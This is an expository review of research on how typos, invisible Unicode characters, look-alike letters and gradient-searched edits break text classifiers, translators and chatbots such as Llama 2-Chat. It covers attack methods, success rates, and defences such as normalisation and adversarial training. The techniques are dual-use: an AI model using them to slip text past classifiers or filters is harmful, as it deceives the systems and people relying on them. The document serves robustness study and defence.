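### Characters that leave no visible trace

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, removed the visible signs as well. Computers store text as numbers assigned by Unicode, a standard that covers more than 140,000 characters, and a font turns the numbers into shapes. The reader sees the shapes but the model receives the numbers, and different numbers can produce the same picture. There are four ways to exploit this:

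| Change to the stored text | What the reader sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| A zero-width character inside a word | No difference | An unknown token, and often a word broken into pieces |
| A look-alike letter from another alphabet (a homoglyph) | The same or nearly the same shape | A rare or unknown token |
| Control codes for right-to-left text | The normal order | The stored order, which is different |
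| An extra character followed by a backspace | No difference | The extra character and the backspace |

Google Translate correctly rendered "paypal" as "PayPal" in Russian, but when the first "a" was replaced with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, it produced the Russian word for "father". In another case, the text appeared on screen as "Send money to account 1234", but the digits were stored in reverse order, and the French translation gave the account number as 4321. Two months earlier, *Fall of Giants* (2021) had studied zero-width characters as an attack on commercial text services.

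Boucher and colleagues chose where to make the changes using a search that keeps a set of candidate placements, combines them at random and retains whichever do more damage. The search needs only the model's output. They tested eight systems, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft, and allowed up to five changes per text. One change lowered performance significantly, and three made most of the models useless. In a targeted attack on a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, five changes produced the label the attacker wanted up to 80.0% of the time, or 79.6% when the attacker could see only the model's chosen label and not its probabilities.

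Zero-width characters had no effect on three of the models. Boucher and colleagues suspect that these models' tokenisers discard the characters, or that the training data included them.

Substituting characters that look the same is the closest text equivalent of tiny pixel changes in images. Morris and colleagues held that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. That is true of printed letters, but different sequences of stored characters can look identical on screen. When they do, a reader cannot tell them apart, so the label and the meaning stay the same and nothing looks suspicious. A synonym swap, such as "movie" for "film", changes the visible text, however close the meanings. Edit distance does not measure visual similarity either. The title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000 invisible characters, so it is 1,000 edits away from a title that looks identical.

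Whether these changes are invisible depends on the software. An unusual font may show a symbol for a zero-width character. Most programs drop deleted characters when someone copies the text, so an attacker who uses backspaces generally has to send the stored text directly to the model.

These attacks are also unusually easy to undo, for the same reason that they are hard to see: they alter only how the text is stored. A program can therefore normalise the text (convert it to a standard form) without removing anything the reader would miss. It can delete zero-width characters, apply the backspaces, put the characters in the order they are displayed, and map look-alikes to ordinary letters. No such rule can undo a synonym swap, since "movie" is an ordinary word that the writer may have chosen. On VIPER's easy set, Eger and colleagues replaced every unusual character with the most similar standard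 one, and performance returned almost to normal.

Look-alikes are the hardest to normalise because Unicode contains so many. Some invisible characters are also needed in normal text. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) points out that Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner in many ordinary words. Boucher and colleagues therefore also tried turning the text into an image and reading it back with character-recognition software. This stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks on their test translator and most of the look-alike attacks, but it lowered the BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%.

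### One typo, several tokens

Models that split words into subword tokens rarely have to treat a misspelled word as unknown. BERT's tokeniser takes the longest fragment in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with what remains. In an invented example, the vocabulary contains "awfully", "awf", "lu" and "ly". The correctly spelled word is a single token, but swapping two letters gives "awfluly", which the tokeniser splits into "awf", "lu" and "ly".

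One small typo has replaced a familiar token with three others and pushed everything after it two places along. The model doesn't receive the letters, so nothing in its input shows that these fragments are a misspelling of "awfully". The fragments are still better than an unknown-word token, but the model can connect them to the word only if it has learned to do so from similar mistakes in its training data.

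### Language models reading misspelled text

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how much this matters for Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chatbot Meta released in 2023. They put each text inside an instruction and read the model's classification from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Charmer-Fast, a faster version of their attack, finds the most important token, then tries different characters at its most sensitive position. The tasks were judging film-review sentences (SST-2), deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and deciding whether one text implies another (RTE). The table gives success rates, with the average number of character edits in brackets.

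| Task | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Charmer-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.8% (5.2) | 41.9% (9.0) | 95.5% (2.6) |
| QNLI | 49.9% (3.9) | 58.9% (10.6) | 93.5% (2.4) |
| RTE | 51.0% (2.7) | 79.6% (7.8) | 97.1% (1.7) |

The two older attacks had succeeded against BERT on 81.4% and 68.5% of the SST-2 sentences, so Llama 2 resisted them considerably better, but it had little protection against a more careful search. Some of Charmer's successes may not be real errors, because a single edit can change a sentence's meaning by turning "not" into "now". HotFlip had a rule against turning one vocabulary word into another, but Charmer has no such rule by default.

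*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) added typos to several tasks at a set rate, which is closer to ordinary users' mistakes than to an attack that searches for the most damaging typo. Accuracy fell as the rate rose, for both large and small models, but how much it fell depended heavily on the task. On XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence implies another, a 10% typo rate barely affected Alibaba's Qwen models. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at a rate of 70%. A classifier can often still choose the right label from the intact words, but misreading one quantity can make a whole calculation wrong.

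Those results pool several languages, so they don't show the effect on English alone, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than those tested. The evidence on English is consistent with these results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) reviews earlier studies, mostly on English, and cites findings that natural misspellings can significantly lower performance and that a few added typos substantially reduce scores on reasoning tasks.

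Look-alike characters have become less effective in attacks. According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), popular language models now recognise many of them and read them as the ordinary character. Some still work, including a variant of the digit 7 that people read easily but most of the models could not identify.

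## How ordinary typos broke neural machine translation

HotFlip and TextBugger choose each change for the damage it does, but translation systems of the same period also failed on spelling mistakes that nobody had chosen to cause harm. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translators on natural noise, which they collected from real writers, and synthetic noise, which a program generated. They called the resulting texts adversarial examples, but they inserted errors at random rather than searching for the most harmful ones, so their scores measure the typical damage from a large number of errors. Separate work attacks translators by searching for a few very harmful edits.

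### Three translators and a supply of mistakes

A translation system with a fixed vocabulary has no entry for a rare word or an unfamiliar verb ending. By 2017 many researchers had moved to systems that work with letters or fragments of words, which can relate a new form to forms seen in training. Belinkov and Bisk tested three such systems, all translating into English. char2char reads and writes character by character. Nematus splits the text into subword tokens. charCNN builds a vector for each word from its letters and writes its translation in whole words. Its filters are six characters wide, like those of the news classifier that HotFlip attacked.

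For char2char and Nematus, they took ready-trained German and Czech models. They trained charCNN themselves on TED talks in French, German and Czech, with between 122,000 and 235,000 sentences per language, and tested all the systems on other TED talks. The program made four kinds of synthetic noise:

| Noise | Change to each word | "noise" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two neighbouring letters change places, but never the first or last | nosie |
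| Mid | All letters between the first and last are in random order | nisoe |
| Rand | All letters are in random order | iones |
| Key | One letter gives way to its neighbour on the keyboard | noide |

Swap and Mid leave words of fewer than four letters alone. Rand and Key apply to every word.

Natural noise was harder to obtain because Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelled texts with translations, so they compiled lists of recorded errors. The French errors came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history and were mostly wrong accents, confused homophones and wrong verb endings. The German errors came from Wikipedia edits and the writing of language learners, and the Czech errors came from essays by non-native speakers. The program then replaced every word in the TED talks that had a recorded error with that error, choosing at random if there were several.

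The German list covered only 1,344 words, but these were common enough for the program to alter 40% of the words in the test. It altered 41% in French and 51% in Czech. The mistakes fell disproportionately on short words; only 25% of German words longer than four letters had a recorded error. Each error is one that a real person made, but hardly anyone misspells that often, so the altered texts are far worse than ordinary bad spelling.

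### The damage

BLEU, the score for overlap with a human translation, runs from 0 to 100. All the systems lost most of theirs:

| Source language and system | Clean | Swap | Rand | Key | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
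| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

Natural errors lowered each system's score by 56% to 69%. Keyboard typos lowered scores much more, but the comparison is unfair because the keyboard test altered every word, while the natural errors altered only about half of the words or fewer.

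Swap keeps every letter in the word but does nearly as much damage as Key, because these systems depend on letter order. A filter in charCNN responds to particular sequences of letters. "Noise" contains "noi", "ois" and "ise", while "nosie" contains "nos", "osi" and "sie", so one swap removes all three original sequences. A swap also breaks up the subword tokens that Nematus takes as input, and Nematus performed worst on German under both Swap and Key.

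People manage such text quite well. A scrambled passage that once circulated widely online asserts that, according to research at Cambridge, the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in place. The German version begins "Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrdige Unievrstit speilt es kenie Rlloe in welcehr Reiehnfogle". Belinkov and Bisk gave it to a native speaker of German who had never seen it, and who translated it without trouble. The machines could not. Nematus copied most of the words into its "English" unchanged. The output of char2char was "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten", and charCNN wrote about crude oil and recycling. (Scrambling is not free for human readers either. In one experiment that Belinkov and Bisk cite, it slowed reading by 11%.)

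One obvious fix is to correct the spelling before translating. To test this, they ran the naturally misspelled texts through Google Translate, first unchanged and then after accepting the first suggestion from Google's spell-checker for every mistake it detected.

| Source language | Clean | Natural errors | After spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
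| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Google's commercial system was about as fragile as the research systems. The spell-checker recovered less than a fifth of the lost translation quality in French and about a third in German. In Czech, where a word has many possible endings, it often suggested many corrections, and using the first one made the translations slightly worse.

### Ignoring the order of the letters

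Belinkov and Bisk tried two remedies. One was a translator, meanChar, for which scrambling makes no difference at all. It represents a word of $n$ letters by the average of their embeddings:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th letter. A sum is the same in any order, so "noise", "nosie" and "iones" all have the same vector. But so do real words that happen to be anagrams, such as the French *chien* (dog) and *niche* (kennel), and the translator has to tell them apart from the rest of the sentence.

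On French, meanChar scored 34.26 on both clean and scrambled text, while charCNN scored 1.71 on fully scrambled text. On clean text, meanChar trailed charCNN by about eight points in French and seven in German. On Czech, it scored only 3.73 to charCNN's 25.99, possibly because so much of a Czech word's meaning depends on its ending. The averaging also did not help with errors that change which letters a word contains. Under keyboard typos, meanChar's French score fell to 4.27, lower than charCNN's.

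### Training on misspelled text

The other remedy was to train the translator on text with errors, by replacing the foreign-language side of the training data with a noisy copy of the same size and keeping the correct English translations. When several kinds of noise were mixed, each sentence got one kind, picked at random. Here are the results for charCNN on French. The average also includes the test on Mid noise.

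| Training text | Clean | Swap | Rand | Key | Natural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 | 15.03 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 | 23.20 |
| Rand | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 | 29.60 |
| Key | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 | 19.10 |
| Natural | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 | 15.54 |
| Rand and Key | 39.23 | 38.85 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 | 35.51 |
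| Rand, Key and natural | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 | 35.70 |

Training on one type of error works very well against that same type. Training on keyboard typos raised the score on them from 8.26 to 38.88, close to the system's score on clean text, but did nothing for swapped letters. The only useful overlap was among the scrambles, where a model trained on fully random letter order could also handle a single swap, but a model trained on single swaps could not handle fully random order.

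Training on a mix of all three kinds gave the best average in each language: 35.70 for French, 30.70 for German and 20.10 for Czech. The French average can mislead because three of its six tests are scrambles. Training on Rand and Key without any natural errors scored almost as well, at 35.51, but still did poorly on natural errors. The full mixture raised the score on natural errors from 18.71 to 31.77, but lost more than five points on clean text.

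It is a little surprising that charCNN can learn to read scrambled words, since its filters were built to detect letters in order. At position $i$ in a word, a filter computes

$$s_i=\sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\cdot e_{i+k-1}$$

where $w_k$ is the set of weights for the $k$-th letter in the window. If training makes all six sets equal, the filter just adds up the letters and their order within the window stops mattering. Belinkov and Bisk measured how much the weights varied across the six positions. They varied very little in the models that had trained on random order, so these models had more or less rediscovered meanChar. The weights varied most after training on keyboard typos or natural errors, which do contain patterns worth detecting, and the mixed model fell in between.

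The mixed model translated the Cambridge passage much better than before, though still oddly, producing "it doesn't matter which technology in a word is going to get the letters". The same approach didn't work for meanChar, whose French scores fell to about 3 after it was trained on all three kinds of noise.

### Why invented errors did not prepare the models for real ones

No combination of synthetic noises helped much with natural errors. The best one raised the French score from 17.42 to 18.71 and the German score from 14.02 to 15.59. In Czech, none of them beat training on clean text.

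To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. About 34% were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for *Trotzdem* and "gekrigt" for *gekriegt*. Another 32% were omitted letters, such as "Babysiter". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and insertions. The four kinds of synthetic noise don't omit letters or take account of pronunciation, so they never produced the types of error that made up about two-thirds of the sample. Forty examples from one language can't give precise percentages, but the gap is large enough that the exact figures hardly matter.

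The success of training on natural errors is also less impressive because the program drew the training and test errors from the same lists, which held fewer than three errors per word on average. Belinkov and Bisk report that the share of unseen words was similar in the naturally misspelled and clean tests, which suggests that the model had already seen most of the misspellings. A model that has often seen "Trozdem" in training can learn it as a second spelling of *Trotzdem*, but this is little evidence of how it would handle a mistake that is not on the list.

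### Synthetic errors that did help

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from much the same data. They used a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and later language models, with charCNN's method of building words from letters. Their training errors were deletions ("whale" becomes "whle"), insertions ("wxhale"), substitutions ("whalz") and swaps ("wahle"). Each word had a 60% chance of staying correct and a 10% chance of each error. They generated new errors on each pass through the training data, whereas Belinkov and Bisk had used one fixed noisy copy. Natural errors appeared only in the test.

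For German, the BLEU scores were as follows:

| Words with a natural error | Clean training | Training with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

At the highest error rate, the training recovered half of the points lost in German, 28% in French, and about 20% in Czech. It did not lower scores on clean text by as much as one point in any language.

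Karpukhin and colleagues then tested how much each type of error contributed. Training on deletions alone raised the German score at the highest error rate by 4.90 points, insertions by 2.51 and swaps by 1.55, while substitutions lowered it by 0.50. When they removed one type from the full mixture, leaving out deletions lowered the score by 8.38 points and leaving out swaps by only 0.27. They guess that deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, so the filters have to learn to handle letters in unexpected places. The result fits the hand count of German errors, in which omissions made up nearly a third. Belinkov and Bisk had trained on substitutions and rearrangements, which helped less in these tests than deletions and insertions.

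The lower error rates in the table matter more for ordinary users. Across the three languages, the model trained on clean text lost between 0.4 and 0.7 BLEU points for every 1% of words misspelled. The loss is large in a text full of mistakes, but someone who misspells one word in fifty would lose only about a point, and at that rate the special training made little difference.

### Did newer translators become robust by themselves?

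None of this training became standard practice in the large systems that followed. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, tested whether those systems still needed it. They compared the older OPUS translators, small transformers that each handle one language pair, with three much larger models: NLLB, which translates between 202 languages; Tower, a language model adapted for translation; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They misspelled between 10% and 100% of the words by swapping, dropping or doubling letters, or by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key.

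They scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that has learned from human ratings to judge a translation against the source and a reference. If $p$ is the share of misspelled words, they fitted a straight line to the decline:

$$\text{COMET}(p)-\text{COMET}(0)\approx \beta p$$

The slope $\beta$ is then the estimated change in score if every word had an error. For English to French, the losses were:

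| | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on clean text | 87.7 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Loss, letters swapped | 71.0 | 21.8 | 18.7 | 4.5 |
| Loss, letter dropped | 64.3 | 21.6 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| Loss, letter doubled | 47.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Loss, neighbouring key | 73.4 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 8.2 |

The four systems perform nearly equally on clean text, but when every word is misspelled, OPUS is useless and GPT-3.5 has barely declined. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) treats a COMET difference as meaningful only if it exceeds 0.5 points. If one word in ten had swapped letters, OPUS would lose an estimated 7 points and GPT-3.5 about 0.4. The pattern held for all eight translation directions tested, though GPT-3.5 was weaker from Korean into English, where swaps lowered its score by 20.9 points.

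It is not clear why this happened. Peters and Martins found a counterexample to the two obvious explanations, model size and training on many languages. M2M, an earlier multilingual translator with 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS, while a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB held up about as well as the 3.3-billion version used in the main comparison. They could rule out deliberate preparation in the open models, since none used a technique designed for robustness.

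As the errors increased, the newer systems, NLLB and GPT-3.5, kept producing fluent English even where translation quality fell. Nematus had produced garbled German, which made the failure obvious. A reader who doesn't know the source language gets no such warning when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

The value of spelling correction has also changed. When at least half the words had errors, a corrector built on a large language model raised OPUS's score by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the corrector. On clean text, the corrector lowered scores by at most 0.11 points. For a strong translator, then, a separate correction step mainly adds another possible source of errors.

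### Language models as translators since 2025

Natural errors still seem to be harder than synthetic ones, at least for small models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* compares how well the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 translates text with random letter changes, errors from Wikipedia's edit history, and simulated typing slips that follow the keyboard layout and leave the first letter of a word unchanged. At an error rate of 10%, all three gave a translation score of about 35. At 70%, the score was 29.7 with the simulated slips, 24.2 with the random changes and 22.5 with the Wikipedia errors. Part of the gap between the last two scores comes from Wikipedia edits that replaced a word with one of a different meaning, which no translator could undo.

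The simulated slips did less damage than random changes, and people judged them more natural in most of the languages tested. A possible explanation is that the model's training text contained similar typos. That would also help explain why Gemma models handled typos better when translating from English than into it, since English makes up the largest share of their training text.

Translating with a language model requires an instruction as well as a text, and users misspell both. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) left the source text intact and put errors into the instruction, with openings such as "Tranzlate dhiss from". They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Spelling mistakes did more harm than clumsy or casual phrasing, but mostly by making the models add unwanted text or answer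 in the wrong language, rather than by making the translations themselves worse. The choice among four correctly spelled instructions affected the results more than most realistic mistakes did, and errors harmed the short instructions least.

### Misspelling on purpose

Typos are a small part of what makes informal writing hard to translate. Karpukhin and colleagues also tried their method on MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations, and found no real benefit. BLEU fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that only 2.18% of the English words in MTNT are misspelled. The posts differ from formal text mainly in their new words, emoticons, borrowings and abbreviations, such as *catho* for *catholique*, and training on random letter changes does not prepare a translator for these.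 Both spelling correctors that Peters and Martins tried lowered the average score on MTNT for every translator. The stronger one improved 29.2% of Tower's translations into French but made 34.5% worse.

Larger models did better on social media text. To isolate the effect of non-standard spelling, Peters and Martins translated both raw tweets and versions cleaned up by hand. From English to German, OPUS's translations of the raw tweets scored 6.5 points lower on an automatic estimate of quality than its translations of the cleaned versions, while the gap for GPT-3.5 was only 1.2 points.

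Such scores assume that everyone agrees on the right translation. They do agree on accidental typos, since translators for all four collections of social media translations that Nishimwe and colleagues examined were told to correct spelling and grammar. But the collections differ on almost everything a writer does deliberately. One renders the French *ouiii* as "yesss", while translators for another remove repeated letters, lowercase the capitals and write out abbreviations. Language models tend to standardize text without being asked, which raises their score on the second collection and lowers it on the first. When Nishimwe and colleagues put a collection's own rules into the prompt, the scores improved. A low score on such text may therefore reflect different style rules rather than a misreading of the source.

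Some of the failures are real, however. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) tested current systems on more than 10,000 samples translated between Chinese and other languages, and found that they often lose a post's tone and style, particularly when the post is emotionally charged.

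## Finding the edits that damage a translation most

One error can do far more harm than the average typo. In 2017, Facebook's translator confused two Arabic words that differ by one character and turned "good morning" into "attack them". Police wrongly arrested the Palestinian man who had posted the greeting. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) begin *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* with this case. All three had worked on HotFlip, and they adapted its gradient method to search for the edits that harm a translation most.

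"On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation" describes attacks on the same type of translator as Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN, using TED talks in French, German and Czech. The white-box attack estimates how much each flip, insertion, deletion or swap of neighbouring letters would raise the translator's loss. As in HotFlip, no edit may produce another word in the vocabulary. Otherwise an attacker could change the German *Nacht* (night) to *nackt* (naked) and count the correct translation, "nude", as an error.

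When Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word once, choosing the edits by gradient rather than at random made little difference. On French, the translator's BLEU score fell from about 37.5 on clean text to 4.27 after gradient-chosen flips and 6.98 after random ones. In German, random letter swaps did slightly more damage than gradient-chosen ones. They concluded that a low score on such a brittle system is weak evidence of an attack's quality, and turned to attacks with a specific goal.

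### Removing a word or forcing one in

To remove a word from the translation, the attack maximises the translator's loss on that word and ignores the rest of the sentence. To put another word in its place, the attack minimises the loss on the new word. Either way, the rest of the translation should stay the same. Let $T$ be the original translation, $T_p$ a copy in which only the chosen word has changed, and $T_{adv}$ the translation of the altered text. The attack succeeds if

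$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T,T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T,T_p)} \ge \alpha$$

where a threshold $\alpha$ close to 1 allows almost no side effects.

For these goals, the gradient made a large difference. This is the average number of characters each attack changed to remove a word:

| Source language | Gradient attack | Random edits |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 |

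The averages include every attack that removed the word, whatever happened to the rest of the sentence. The gradient attack also needed at most about a quarter as many queries, but the running times were similar because it had to compute and sort the gradients.

Forcing a particular word into the translation is harder, because the translator chooses from tens of thousands of words. The main test therefore targeted the translator's second choice at that position. In one German sentence, changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in the English translation. When the target was the translator's 100th choice, the success rate was less than a tenth as high. To replace "competition" with "throwaway", the attack had to change "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no German reader could decipher, so it is hard to call the result a translation error.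 The translator was also weak to begin with. Even in the unaltered version of the psychotherapist sentence, it translated the German for "violin maker" as "wizard maker".

Adversarial training worked much better here than it had for HotFlip's news classifier, but the translator was tested on the same quick attack it had trained on, whereas HotFlip's classifier was tested on a stronger one. Under an attack that made one gradient-chosen edit per word, adversarial training raised the French BLEU score from 5.36 to 31.94 and lowered the score on clean text by only 0.39. Natural misspellings, which the translator had not trained on, are a fairer test. On these, adversarial training raised the score from 19.17 to 23.65, while training on random edits of the same four kinds raised it to 21.59.

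### Seq2Sick: choosing words for the translation

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked an LSTM that translated English into German word by word. Their white-box attack has two possible goals: a translation that differs from the original at every position, or one that contains certain chosen words. For a single chosen word $k$, the loss is

$$L=\min_t\ \max\Bigl\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{y\neq k} z_t^{(y)}-z_t^{(k)}\Bigr\}$$

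where $z_t^{(y)}$ is the translator's score for word $y$ at position $t$ of its output. The loss reaches its minimum once $k$ beats every other word by a margin $\epsilon$ at any one position. If there are several chosen words, the attack rules out positions that one of them already occupies, so that they don't compete for the same place.

The attack looks for a change $\delta_i$ to the embedding $x_i$ of each source word that minimises

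$$L(\mathbf{x}+\delta)+\lambda_1\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2+\lambda_2\sum_i\min_{w\in W}\|x_i+\delta_i-w\|_2$$

where $W$ is the set of embeddings of real words. The first sum penalises each word by the size of its change, which pushes most of the changes to exactly zero and leaves those words alone. The second keeps the vectors near real words, and after every step the attack moves each vector to the nearest one. When Cheng and colleagues tried looking up the nearest words only at the end, on a model that summarises news, all 100 attempts to force in chosen words failed.

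They tested the translator on 500 English sentences with an average length of 11.5 words:

| Goal | Success rate | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|
| A different word at every position | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One chosen word | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two chosen words | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three chosen words | 69.6% | 5.3 |

When the attack had to force three chosen words into the translation, it replaced nearly half of an average sentence. The examples also weaken the claim that the translator failed. One edit turned "A child is splashing in the water" into the ungrammatical "A children is unionists in the water". Another changed "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes" to get *Hund sitzt* ("dog sits") into the German, but any correct translation of the edited text would contain *Hund*.

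Cheng and colleagues checked whether their changes preserved meaning only by running a sentiment classifier on 500 of the altered news sentences. The sentiment changed in 2.2% of them. In one news example, "north korea is entering its fourth winter" became "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". The altered sentence is no more positive than the original, but it no longer mentions Korea.

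### Comparing the damage on both sides

An edit that changes the meaning of a sentence also changes its correct translation, even if a classifier's correct label would stay the same. Michel and colleagues therefore proposed that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source but destroy it in the translation, and they gave a way to measure both.

Let $x$ be the source sentence, $\hat{x}$ the altered version, $y$ a human reference translation, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ the machine's translations of $x$ and $\hat{x}$. A similarity score $s_{src}(x,\hat{x})$ between 0 and 1 compares the two source sentences. Another, $s_{tgt}$, compares each machine translation with the reference. The relative decrease on the target side is

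$$d_{tgt}=1-\frac{s_{tgt}(y,\hat{y}_M)}{s_{tgt}(y,y_M)}$$

or 0 if the translation of the altered text scores at least as well as the original one. Dividing by the original score makes languages comparable, because a translator that starts with a high score has further to fall. The success score adds the two sides:

$$\mathcal{S}=s_{src}+d_{tgt}$$

If $\mathcal{S}$ is above 1, then $d_{tgt}$ is greater than $1-s_{src}$, the similarity that the source sentence lost. This means the attack has damaged the translation more than the source.

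As the similarity score, they mainly used chrF, which compares short sequences of characters. If $P$ is the share of one text's sequences that also occur in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in that text, then

$$\text{chrF}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

They set $\beta=2$, which gives more weight to $R$. Unlike BLEU, chrF gives partial credit for a different form of the right word, such as "translated" for "translates".

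In one French example, the attack misspelled three words of "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", producing "Ilss", "dierctement" and "engagaent". The reference translation is "They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits", but the machine's translation of the misspelled sentence was just "de plus." The source similarity was 0.8089 and the relative decrease was 0.8406, so

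$$\mathcal{S}=0.8089+0.8406=1.6495$$

The source lost 0.1911 of its similarity and the translation lost 0.8406 of its score, more than four times as much.

Their example of an unsuccessful attack is less convincing. "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The source scored 0.5446 and the damage to the translation scored 0, even though French readers would easily understand the altered sentence and the translation has lost the month. The definition of success may be right, but the scores depend on how good the similarity measure is.

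### A gradient word swap with two limits

Michel and colleagues tested their criterion with an attack that uses HotFlip's estimate to replace whole words, three per sentence. Its loss rises as the translator becomes more likely to get the next word wrong. They ran the attack without limits and then with each of two:

- **Nearest neighbours.** The new word must be one of the 10 nearest to the old one in the translator's own embeddings. This also makes the gradient's estimate more reliable, because it holds best for small moves.
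- **Letter swaps.** The new word must be the old one with neighbouring inner letters swapped, and it must not be in the vocabulary. If no swap works, the attack repeats the last letter.

In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unlimited attack replaced *Pourquoi* with *construisant* ("building"), the nearest-neighbour attack replaced it with *interrogez* ("interrogate"), and the letter swap changed it to "Puorquoi". The table gives average scores for French to English on a scale of 0 to 100, so an $\mathcal{S}$ of 100 means the source and the translation were damaged equally.

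| Translator | Limit | Source chrF | Relative decrease in target chrF | $\mathcal{S}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, whole words | None | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| | Nearest neighbours | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| | Letter swaps | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |
| Transformer, subwords | None | 72.65 | 25.28 | 97.93 |
| | Nearest neighbours | 76.54 | 18.63 | 95.17 |
| | Letter swaps | 87.99 | 17.85 | 105.84 |

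The unrestricted attack did about as much damage to the French as to the English. Restricting it to nearest neighbours preserved the source slightly better but damaged the translation less, so its success score was lower. Only letter swaps had an average success score above 100 for every language and translator tested, and the margin was small.

Part of that advantage comes from chrF, since a word with two letters swapped shares more character sequences with the original than a synonym does. Under METEOR, a measure that gives credit for synonyms, the nearest-neighbour changes had higher source similarity than the letter swaps in Czech and German, but not in French.

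To see which measure best matched human judgement, they had people rate 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning and both well formed). There were 300 pairs for each version of the attack, with equal numbers of one-, two- and three-word changes. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if they disagreed. Raters also compared 1,200 English translations with their references. The correlations with the ratings were:

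| Sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF matched human ratings best, although its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. Even in French, its correlation with the ratings was 0.586, which accounts for only about a third of their variation. For letter swaps alone, the correlation was 0.383. 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78, but this doesn't mean that most pairs above 78 had kept their meaning.

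The limits also mattered for adversarial training. Michel and colleagues trained the word-level LSTM on altered French sentences paired with the original English translations, then attacked it with letter swaps:

| Training sentences | chrF on clean text | Relative decrease under letter swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 55.67 | 23.60 |
| Altered without limits | 53.39 | 25.67 |
| Altered by letter swaps | 55.60 | 15.72 |

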